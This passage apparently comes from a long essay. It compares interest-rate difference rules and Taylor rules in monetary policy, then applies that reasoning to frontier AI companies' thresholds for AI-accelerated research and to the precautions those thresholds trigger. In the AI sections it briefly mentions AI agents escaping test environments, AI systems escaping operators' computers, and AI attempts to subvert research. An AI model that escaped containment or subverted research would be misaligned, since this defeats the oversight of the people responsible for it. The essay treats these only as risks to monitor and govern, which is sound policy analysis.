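A rule that works in one model may depend on features that real economies lack. Levin, Wieland and Williams checked for this in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (1998) by comparing rules in four models of the US economy. For each type of rule, they calculated the best combinations of stable output and stable inflation that a central bank could achieve while limiting swings in interest rates.

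In all four models, rules that set the change in the interest rate did much better than rules that set its level. A simple rule tuned to one model remained close to the best achievable in all four. More complicated rules, with extra variables or more past data, gained almost nothing in the model they were designed for and typically did badly in the other three, because the extra parameters let a designer fit details that differed between the models.

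This only partly supports the difference rule. Levin and colleagues let the change in the interest rate respond to the level of the output gap, so the central bank in their models could ignore the natural rate of interest but still had to estimate potential output. All four models also assumed rational expectations.

*Evaluating Rules in the Fed's Report and Measuring Discretion* (Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland, 2019) extended the comparison to seven models, including an old Keynesian one. They point out that each model's optimal rule beats any simple rule in that model by construction. The useful comparison is how far a simple rule falls short of the optimal rules across all seven models.

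### Economies that look backward

Orphanides and Williams themselves found the most damaging result for the difference rule when they repeated their test in two other models. In the "new synthesis" model, inflation and unemployment depend on expectations even more than in the main model. In the "accelerationist" model, inflation depends on past inflation, and expectations hardly matter. The table compares the difference rule with a general rule designed for perfect knowledge, with both rules tuned to each model.

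| Model | Difference rule | General rule at s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.46 | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| New synthesis | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| Accelerationist | 5.13 | 2.19 | 2.53 | 3.54 | 5.24 |

In the accelerationist model, the difference rule more than doubles the loss at s = 0 and produces a smaller loss only at s = 3. Without forward-looking behaviour, a central bank gains nothing from people knowing that it will keep raising rates. Rate changes take time to work, so if the bank raises rates until inflation is back on target, it has already raised them too far and has to reverse. These swings can grow until the policy destabilises the economy.

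Orphanides and Williams reply that part of their advice still holds. In this model too, larger errors call for interest rates that move more slowly and respond less to the unemployment gap, though the best rule doesn't ignore the gap entirely.

They also looked for a single difference rule for a bank that considers the three models equally likely. This rule responds more strongly to inflation, with θπ = 1.28, and its losses are 1.88, 0.74 and 5.27, an average of 2.63. At s = 1, a bank that knew the right model but wrongly trusted its natural rates would average 2.64 with the rules in the table. So in this comparison, not knowing the model leads to about the same average loss as moderate overconfidence. However, the rule does much worse than its average in the accelerationist case, and no choice of values for the difference rule can fix this.

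### Useful information thrown away

Jonathan Parker, an economist who also commented on the paper, objected to ignoring the natural rates because even a noisy estimate contains information, and the best policy would weight it by its reliability. He also thought economists could make better estimates. One method infers the natural rate of unemployment from the age structure of the workforce, since young people change jobs more often. When Parker applied it using only the data available at the time, its estimates were close to those it gave with hindsight. He acknowledged that this showed that the method was stable but did not prove it right.

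His first point is correct in principle, but the simulations suggest that the information helps only a little. At s = 1, the best general rule still uses both natural rates and has a loss of 1.40, only 4% below the difference rule's 1.46. By s = 2, that same rule is slightly worse than the difference rule. A bank would gain from the information only if it could be confident that its errors were small, and by Orphanides and Williams's own measurements it rarely could be.

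The difference rule does not avoid estimation entirely either. In discussing the paper, Gregory Mankiw noted that a slight modification would make the rule respond to the gap between unemployment and an average of its past values. If that average is treated as a rough estimate of the natural rate, the modified rule is much like a Taylor rule. The original difference rule then amounts to using last quarter's unemployment as the estimate, which is crude but keeps errors from lasting long.

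Parker's other doubts are harder to answer. He thought the three models were too similar to prove much. He also questioned the penalty on erratic interest rates, which favours rules that change rates slowly, because he saw no obvious harm from volatile short-term rates beyond their effects on inflation and unemployment.

### Yellen's warning about overshooting

Yellen feared that a difference rule with the wrong values could cause serious instability. She based this on her experience at the Fed, which she joined in August 1994, while it was raising rates. She recalled that at each meeting, members looked for signs that the economy was slowing and kept raising rates until they found some. A difference rule works in much the same way. Because monetary policy takes effect with long delays, the committee could easily have raised rates too far. The Taylor rule reassured her because it gave an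 endpoint of about 6%, and the increases did end there.

Yellen also challenged the idea that the Fed's success in the 1990s resembled the difference rule. In Orphanides and Williams's simulation of that decade, the natural rate of unemployment falls by 1.5 points. The rule designed for perfect knowledge then lowers inflation by almost 6 points, into deflation, while the difference rule avoids this. But the difference rule also responds strongly to changes in actual unemployment. Its coefficient on those changes, θΔu, is −5.96, so each one-point fall in unemployment adds about six points to the interest rate. Yellen calculated that, given how much unemployment actually fell, the rule would have raised interest rates above 10% by 1996.

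She admitted that the calculation is somewhat unfair, because higher rates would have changed the economy and so changed what the rule later prescribed. It still shows that the Fed did not follow the rule. A Taylor rule with a fixed natural unemployment rate of 5.5% and a fixed natural interest rate of 2.5% matched the Fed's decisions very closely from 1993 to mid-1998, because inflation and unemployment fell together and their effects on the rule offset each other.

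Her remaining objection was that the paper's overconfident central bank was a straw man, because real committees revise their estimates when forecasts fail and do not leave inflation far from target for years just to follow a formula. From 1969 to 2000, actual inflation and unemployment were not much more volatile than the model predicted under the difference rule. Parker similarly read the paper more as advice for economists and a defence of the Fed than as advice for the Fed.

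The discussants also disagreed about whether a central bank should follow any rule mechanically. Richard Cooper pointed out that airliners have excellent autopilots and still carry two pilots. Mankiw replied that a rule can serve as a reference point without being binding. A bank that uses rules this way can check a difference rule and a Taylor rule against each other, since the first shows which way to move interest rates and the second shows roughly where to stop.

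### Tests with people who learn

The results from 2002 did not cover the case where people neither know the economy perfectly nor simply project the past. Orphanides and Williams (2005), in *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge*, modeled people who forecast with an equation they re-estimate every quarter, giving more weight to recent data. A run of high inflation then raises expected inflation, which raises actual inflation further.

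They tried 12 versions of the economy that differed in the speed of learning and the amount of drift in the natural rates. A Taylor-type rule designed for perfect knowledge had an average loss of 35.7, compared with 13.2 for a difference rule designed in the same way. These losses use different weights from the ones in 2002. When they redesigned both rules to do well across all 12 versions, the Taylor-type rule's loss fell to 20.2, while the difference rule's fell only slightly, to 12.8.

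The difference rule hardly needed redesigning. Its response to inflation went from 0.9 to 1.1, and its response to the change in unemployment went from −2.7 to −2.6. For the Taylor-type rule, the response to inflation had to rise from 0.6 to 1.6, and the response to the unemployment gap had to shrink from −3.2 to −1.7. This partly answers the objection about backward-looking economies, since people in this model learn from the past. But expected inflation still has a large direct effect in the model, so it favors the difference rule more than the accelerationist model does.

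Learning causes problems even when the central bank knows the natural rates. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* (Orphanides and Williams, 2007), a Taylor-type rule designed for rational expectations did nearly 60% worse than the best rule of its type, even though the natural rates were constant and known. Its weak response to inflation let expectations drift. The rules that did well across versions of the model moved interest rates more slowly, reacted more strongly to inflation, and gave less weight to the unemployment gap.

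### Targeting natural growth

More recently, Orphanides has proposed a version of the difference rule that uses the growth of national income. Orphanides (2024), in *Enhancing resilience with natural growth targeting*, sets the quarterly change in the interest rate at

Δi = θ(n − n\*)

where n is the forecast growth of total income in dollars, and n\* is the "natural" growth rate, equal to the 2% inflation target plus the growth of potential output. With θ = 0.5, if forecasters expect income to grow by 6% and natural growth is 4%, the bank raises its rate by one point.

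The formula follows from the Taylor rule in three steps. Orphanides replaces inflation with the price level, so that the rule responds to how far prices have strayed from their intended path. He then takes the change from one quarter to the next, which turns the price level back into inflation and the output gap, y, into its change:

Δi = θ(π − π\*) + θΔy

The change in the output gap is the growth of real output minus the growth of potential output. Adding this to the inflation gap gives n − n\*.

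Under this rule, the bank no longer needs to estimate the natural rates of interest and unemployment or the level of potential output, but it still needs to estimate the growth rate of potential output. If it overestimates that rate by one point, inflation settles one point above target. Orphanides argues that errors about growth are about ten times smaller than errors about levels. In the late 1990s, however, forecasters underestimated trend productivity growth by about a point for several years, and the same mistake in this rule would have kept inflation about a point below target.

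Orphanides compared the rule's prescriptions with the Fed's decisions since the early 1990s, using only forecasts that professional economists had published at the time. The two stayed fairly close until 2021. In every quarter of that year the Fed's rate was more than one percentage point below the rule's, and the average difference was 1.62 points. Inflation reached a forty-year high the next year, and the Fed then raised rates at an unprecedented pace.

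He had published the rule with the same value of θ in 2003, so he did not design it to catch this mistake. But the comparison takes the economy's actual path as given, so it does not show how the economy would have fared under the rule. Agreement with the Fed in earlier years is evidence of good policy only if the Fed was right in those years. The rule can also miss sudden events. The survey for the first quarter of 2020 went out in February, before forecasters knew how badly the pandemic would hit the economy.

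The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) includes a difference rule among the four that its officials regularly consult:

R(t) = R(t−1) + 0.5(π − 2) − (u(t) − u(t−4))

The rule uses the change in unemployment over a whole year, so a one-point fall in a single quarter adds one point to the interest rate in each of four quarters, starting with the quarter of the fall, for a total of four points. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that supporters value such rules because they don't require estimates of natural rates, but it cites research finding that they often make employment and inflation more volatile than Taylor-type rules do.

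Orphanides considers this version of little use, because the Fed calculates it from past and revised data, which made it erratic around the pandemic. He prefers short-term forecasts, which allow for the delay before interest rates take effect. But *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) summarises a 2003 study in which Levin, Wieland and Williams found that rules based on forecasts were not substantially better than simple rules based on outcomes.

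The Fed's actual decisions also show some of the gradualism that did well in the simulations. *Double Inertia, Taylor Rules, and Monetary Policy Gradualism* (Crawley, Goodwin and colleagues, 2026) found that, over recent decades, a rule that gradually adjusts both the interest rate and its pace of change explains more than twice as much of the variation in the Fed's rate changes as a rule that gradually adjusts only the rate. This result only describes what the Fed did, and gradual moves were part of the problem in 2021, when the Fed kept its rate near zero for too long and then had to raise it by more than four points in a year.

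## Setting triggers for action on AI

An AI company may take months or years to build stronger security or better tools for supervising thousands of AI agents, whereas a central bank can correct its interest rate at its next meeting. Some AI companies have therefore set triggers, which are observations chosen in advance that set off a stated action. Their triggers for AI-accelerated research depend on quantities that nobody can observe, and each company decides for itself whether it has reached a trigger.

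### How Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can reach in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

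- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier pace.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

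In April, Anthropic clarified its earlier wording because some readers had taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large, since by Greenblatt's formula doubling productivity makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic cannot observe what its pace would be without AI, and it can only estimate its current pace and how much of the speed-up comes from AI. The words "expect" and "plausible" let it act before settling these questions.

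*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify an acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading.

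According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. On 6 November, after METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's own reasoning, because the filing does not identify the future models or give the acceleration the company expects from them, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's report.

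Anthropic's policy does not require a pause when the threshold is met. The company plans ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and stronger attempts to break its own safeguards. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

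Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the report afterwards and must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. The Trust is meant to be independent, and its trustees have no financial stake. It elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), while the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

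Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the law requires it to withhold. But the November decision was about expected progress, so it may not have triggered this requirement.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

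The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Four months at that pace would equal 20 months of progress at the old one, so this measure could confirm an acceleration very late. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so the definitions may change.

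Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The lower one applies when AI has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. The higher one applies when AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| Threshold | What nobody can observe | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pace doubles, plausibly because of AI | The true pace, the pace without AI, and future progress | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
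| OpenAI, High: every researcher gains a skilled assistant | What the same researchers would achieve without AI | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical: a new generation in a fifth of the time | Whether two generations are equally large improvements | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind: progress substantially faster because of AI | The pace without AI | Google DeepMind |

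Thresholds for specific abilities are easier to judge than thresholds for acceleration. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded after further tests that the model had. OpenAI could keep testing the same model until the answer was clear. To measure an acceleration, a company has to wait for new models, and no test can show how fast it would have progressed without AI.

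### Turning signals into a probability

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a company. She then sees a faster rise in a capability index, higher productivity estimates from staff, and a faster fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Each signal had a 60% chance of appearing if the acceleration is real and a 20% chance if it is not. The ratio of these chances, called the likelihood ratio, is 3.

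To combine the signals, she converts her starting probability into odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and multiplies by each likelihood ratio:

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

Odds of 6.75 to 1 are a probability of 87%.

This calculation assumes the signals are independent. If all three repeat one underlying signal, for example because staff and analysts are reacting to the same coding tests, she should multiply by 3 only once, which gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%.

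She may not know whether the signals are independent or copies. If she puts the chance that they are copies at 10%, the answer falls from 87% to 70%, and at 50% it falls to just under 50%. Even a small chance of copying has a large effect because three independent false signals would appear together only 0.8% of the time, while three copies of one false signal would appear 20% of the time. Perfect agreement is therefore also evidence that the signals share a source.

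The absence of a signal is also evidence. In this example, each missing signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If two of three independent signals appear, the probability is 53%. An analyst who collects only signs of acceleration will end up too confident.

### How sure to be before acting

The probability at which action becomes worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, where someone takes a precaution and there was no acceleration. Let M be the cost of a miss, where the acceleration was real and nobody took the precaution. If p is the probability of an acceleration, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when p is above

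p\* = F/(F + M)

M includes only the harm the precaution would have prevented. If a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm and a precaution makes it two percentage points less likely, M is 20.

The table applies this formula to the official's starting probability of 20% and to her two possible conclusions.

| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | p\* | Act at 20%? | Act at 43%? | Act at 87%? |
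|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | No | No | Yes |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | No | No | No |

Someone with the costs in the top row would act before seeing any of the signals, and someone with the costs in the bottom row would not act even after seeing all three. They could agree on every number about AI progress and still disagree about what to do. Whether the signals are independent greatly affects the probability, but it changes the decision only in the row with equal costs.

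Companies and the public may also bear different losses from the same mistake. A company pays for most of its precautions, but much of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for society but only twice as bad for the company, society should act once the probability of fast takeoff reaches about 5%, while the company's own interests favor waiting until 33%. This is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company, even if its estimates are honest.

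The calculation also depends on what rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If rivals would soon cause the same harm, a pause by one company might prevent only a twentieth of it. M would then fall from 20 to 1, and p\* would rise from 5% to 50%. An agreement that also bound the rivals would lower p\* again.

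The formula assumes that the only choices are to act now or never. If better evidence is due next month and little can go wrong before then, waiting may be wise even when p is above p\*. If a precaution takes a year to build, it may be wise to start even when p is below p\*.

### The case against acting early

A false alarm delays the benefits of AI. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion, accept that faster AI progress could bring medical cures years or decades sooner. They also warn that governments could abuse the power to slow research, for example by restricting every company except a favoured one.

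The danger may also arrive more slowly than the capabilities. AI could become superhuman in cybersecurity or mathematics long before it is superhuman in everything else. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for physical experiments, scarce materials and regulators. AI might also speed up safety research, and a pause would then delay some of the work that makes later models safer.

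False alarms also reduce credibility. If a government tests for acceleration every quarter, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 64%. After one or two expensive mistakes, companies and voters may ignore a correct warning.

These objections apply much more to some precautions than to others. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to compute costs. If that applied to every experiment, Greenblatt's formula implies that overall progress would at first slow by about 5%. A pause stops progress completely while it lasts. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that it described this as harmful to its competitive position.

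Each precaution therefore needs its own p\*, the probability of an acceleration above which it is worthwhile. Suppose detailed logging of AI agents costs 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm in an acceleration, while a pause costs 30 units and would prevent 60. Then p\* is 2% for logging and 50% for the pause. An official who puts the probability of an acceleration at 20% should require logging but not yet a pause.

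A government that drafts its rules before an acceleration has time to consult companies and correct mistakes, which helps answer another common objection, that early rules will be badly designed. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues worry that rapid progress could push governments into rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. That worry is a better argument against writing rules in a hurry than against preparing early.

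### A difference rule for AI

The difference rule for interest rates did well in many simulations because it needed no estimate of a natural rate. A similar rule for AI would tighten precautions as observed growth rises and loosen them as it falls, without first settling which growth regime applies. The version below is an original adaptation, made by analogy, and nobody has tested it:

P(t) = P(t−1) + a(h − h\*) + b(g(t) − g(t−1))

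P is the level of precautions, measured in steps. g is the growth of a capability index over the past 12 months, and h is the rate of serious incidents, such as AI agents escaping from a test environment. h\* is the highest rate the government or company will tolerate, which is a policy choice, like an inflation target. a and b set how strongly precautions respond.

The steps could come from measures that Chan and colleagues propose. A government might begin with detailed reporting, then require independent tests before a company uses a model internally, then limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and finally pause certain research workloads.

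Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, incidents stay at the tolerated level, and the rule adds one step for each extra five points of annual growth. The table shows how many steps the rule would add under three growth paths.

| What happens to the index | After 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It jumps by 6 points, then returns to the old pace | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
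| Its pace doubles once | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Its pace doubles every year | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

After a year, the rule responds almost equally to the one-off jump and to the pace that keeps doubling. It then loosens after the one-off jump and tightens if the pace keeps doubling, without anyone having to decide which path is real. But in the first six months, it responds least to the most dangerous path.

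If precautions start out too lax, the incident term keeps tightening them until the incident rate falls to the tolerated level. Without this term, precautions would not change while growth was steady, however many incidents occurred.

The difference rule also depends less on the baseline than a single threshold does. Anthropic's new pace is 1.8 or 2.1 times its old one, depending on the baseline, and only the second figure passes a threshold of 2. The difference rule would add either 2.5 or 3.0 steps, so changing the baseline would matter much less.

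If each score has an independent error of 2 points, the error in annual growth is about 2.8 points, or a little over half a step. A government should therefore ignore small changes. It should also calculate both growth rates from the same vintage of the index, because new benchmarks could otherwise change P without any change in AI.

### Where the comparison with central banks breaks down

A central bank that reacts too late gets high inflation, which it can later bring down with some economic harm. Some harms from AI may be impossible to reverse. A company cannot take back a stolen model, and Chan and colleagues fear that AI systems could escape their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. They also point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. A rule triggered only by incidents protects poorly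 against a harm that is catastrophic the first time. One remedy is to tighten precautions quickly and loosen them slowly, but random errors would then raise precautions more often than lower them.

There is also no long record to use in choosing a and b. AI researchers have one or two accelerations to study, and they disagree about the causes. Orphanides and Williams had more than three decades of quarterly data, and their difference rule still did badly in an economy where people based their expectations on the past.

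The delay may be longer than the time available. In the earlier example with β = 0.3, the index grows by 6.5 points a year at first. The rule would add about a quarter of a step in the first year and a little under one more in the second. That would leave 16 months before capability became infinite. Many safeguards take years to establish, so the rule is useful only for switching on precautions that already exist.

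Companies can also influence the numbers by delaying a release, choosing favourable benchmarks or failing to report an incident, and they have strong incentives to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic has made self-improving AI the core of its business plan and is warning that it will lose to rivals without such AI.

Expectations helped the difference rule in the simulated economies, but they could make it less effective for AI. A company that expects tighter regulation might rush its largest training runs or hide its progress.

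A final difference is that interest rates affect the economic data the central bank watches, while better logging or security has little effect on capability growth. Only limits on research would slow that growth. Slower growth would lower g and loosen the rule again, so badly chosen values could cause the repeated overshooting that Yellen feared in monetary policy.

### Thresholds, steps and standing precautions

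A single threshold is easy to announce, and people can hold a company to it, but the decision to act then depends on one disputed number. The threshold can also change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity about a revision this February, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

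If responses increase in steps, each measurement error does less harm. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model.

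OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to saturate, but it may miss gains from the later training that teaches models to reason. The company has not yet proposed a number for the threshold or a way to pass the check.

Some precautions make sense in every growth regime. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models during research, testing and monitoring them when staff begin to use them, and guarding against misuse after release. None of these precautions depends on an estimate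 of acceleration, so revising that estimate cannot undermine them. However, companies bear the burden of maintaining them even in years when the risk is low, and a fixed level of protection may be too weak for much stronger models.

It is probably best to keep precautions with a low p\* in place at all times and introduce the expensive ones in steps. A single threshold can still work as a backstop, for instance by forcing an outside review.

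### What governments could ask to see

Governments need data to set their own triggers, and companies now choose whether to share it. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that most information about AI's risks comes from the companies and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Chan, Winter and their co-authors find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which indicators to report.

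They propose that governments consider requiring standard reports on three subjects:

- How likely an intelligence explosion is. This would include how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, which economists need to estimate the returns to research.
- Whether one has begun, judged from the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of improvement in algorithms.
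- Whether people still control the research, judged from how AI influences major decisions and from incidents involving internal systems.

Anthropic already collects some of this data. Chan and colleagues cite company figures in which the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If every large developer reported this share using the same definition, a government could see whether the change was limited to one company.

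Confidential reports would keep such figures from rivals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, suggests that governments begin with the capital share, the distribution of compute, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. It also suggests that governments might receive these figures only as industry-wide totals. Totals protect trade secrets better, but they could hide an acceleration at a single company.

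Reports can also be wrong, so Chan, Winter and their co-authors suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies. They compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. A government could limit the strictest requirements to companies whose AI is among the most capable at research, though it would have to decide where to set the threshold. Mowshowitz supports a quicker route for Anthropic, in which Congress would subpoena METR's full report and the company's own analysis.

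Disclosure would shorten the delay in recognising an acceleration, but perhaps not by much. A government that had read Anthropic's private estimate in August would have saved only about three of the thirteen months that outsiders needed in 2026. Internal data would help more with finding the cause, because records of research compute and staff time could show how much of a speed-up came from AI, which public benchmarks cannot do.
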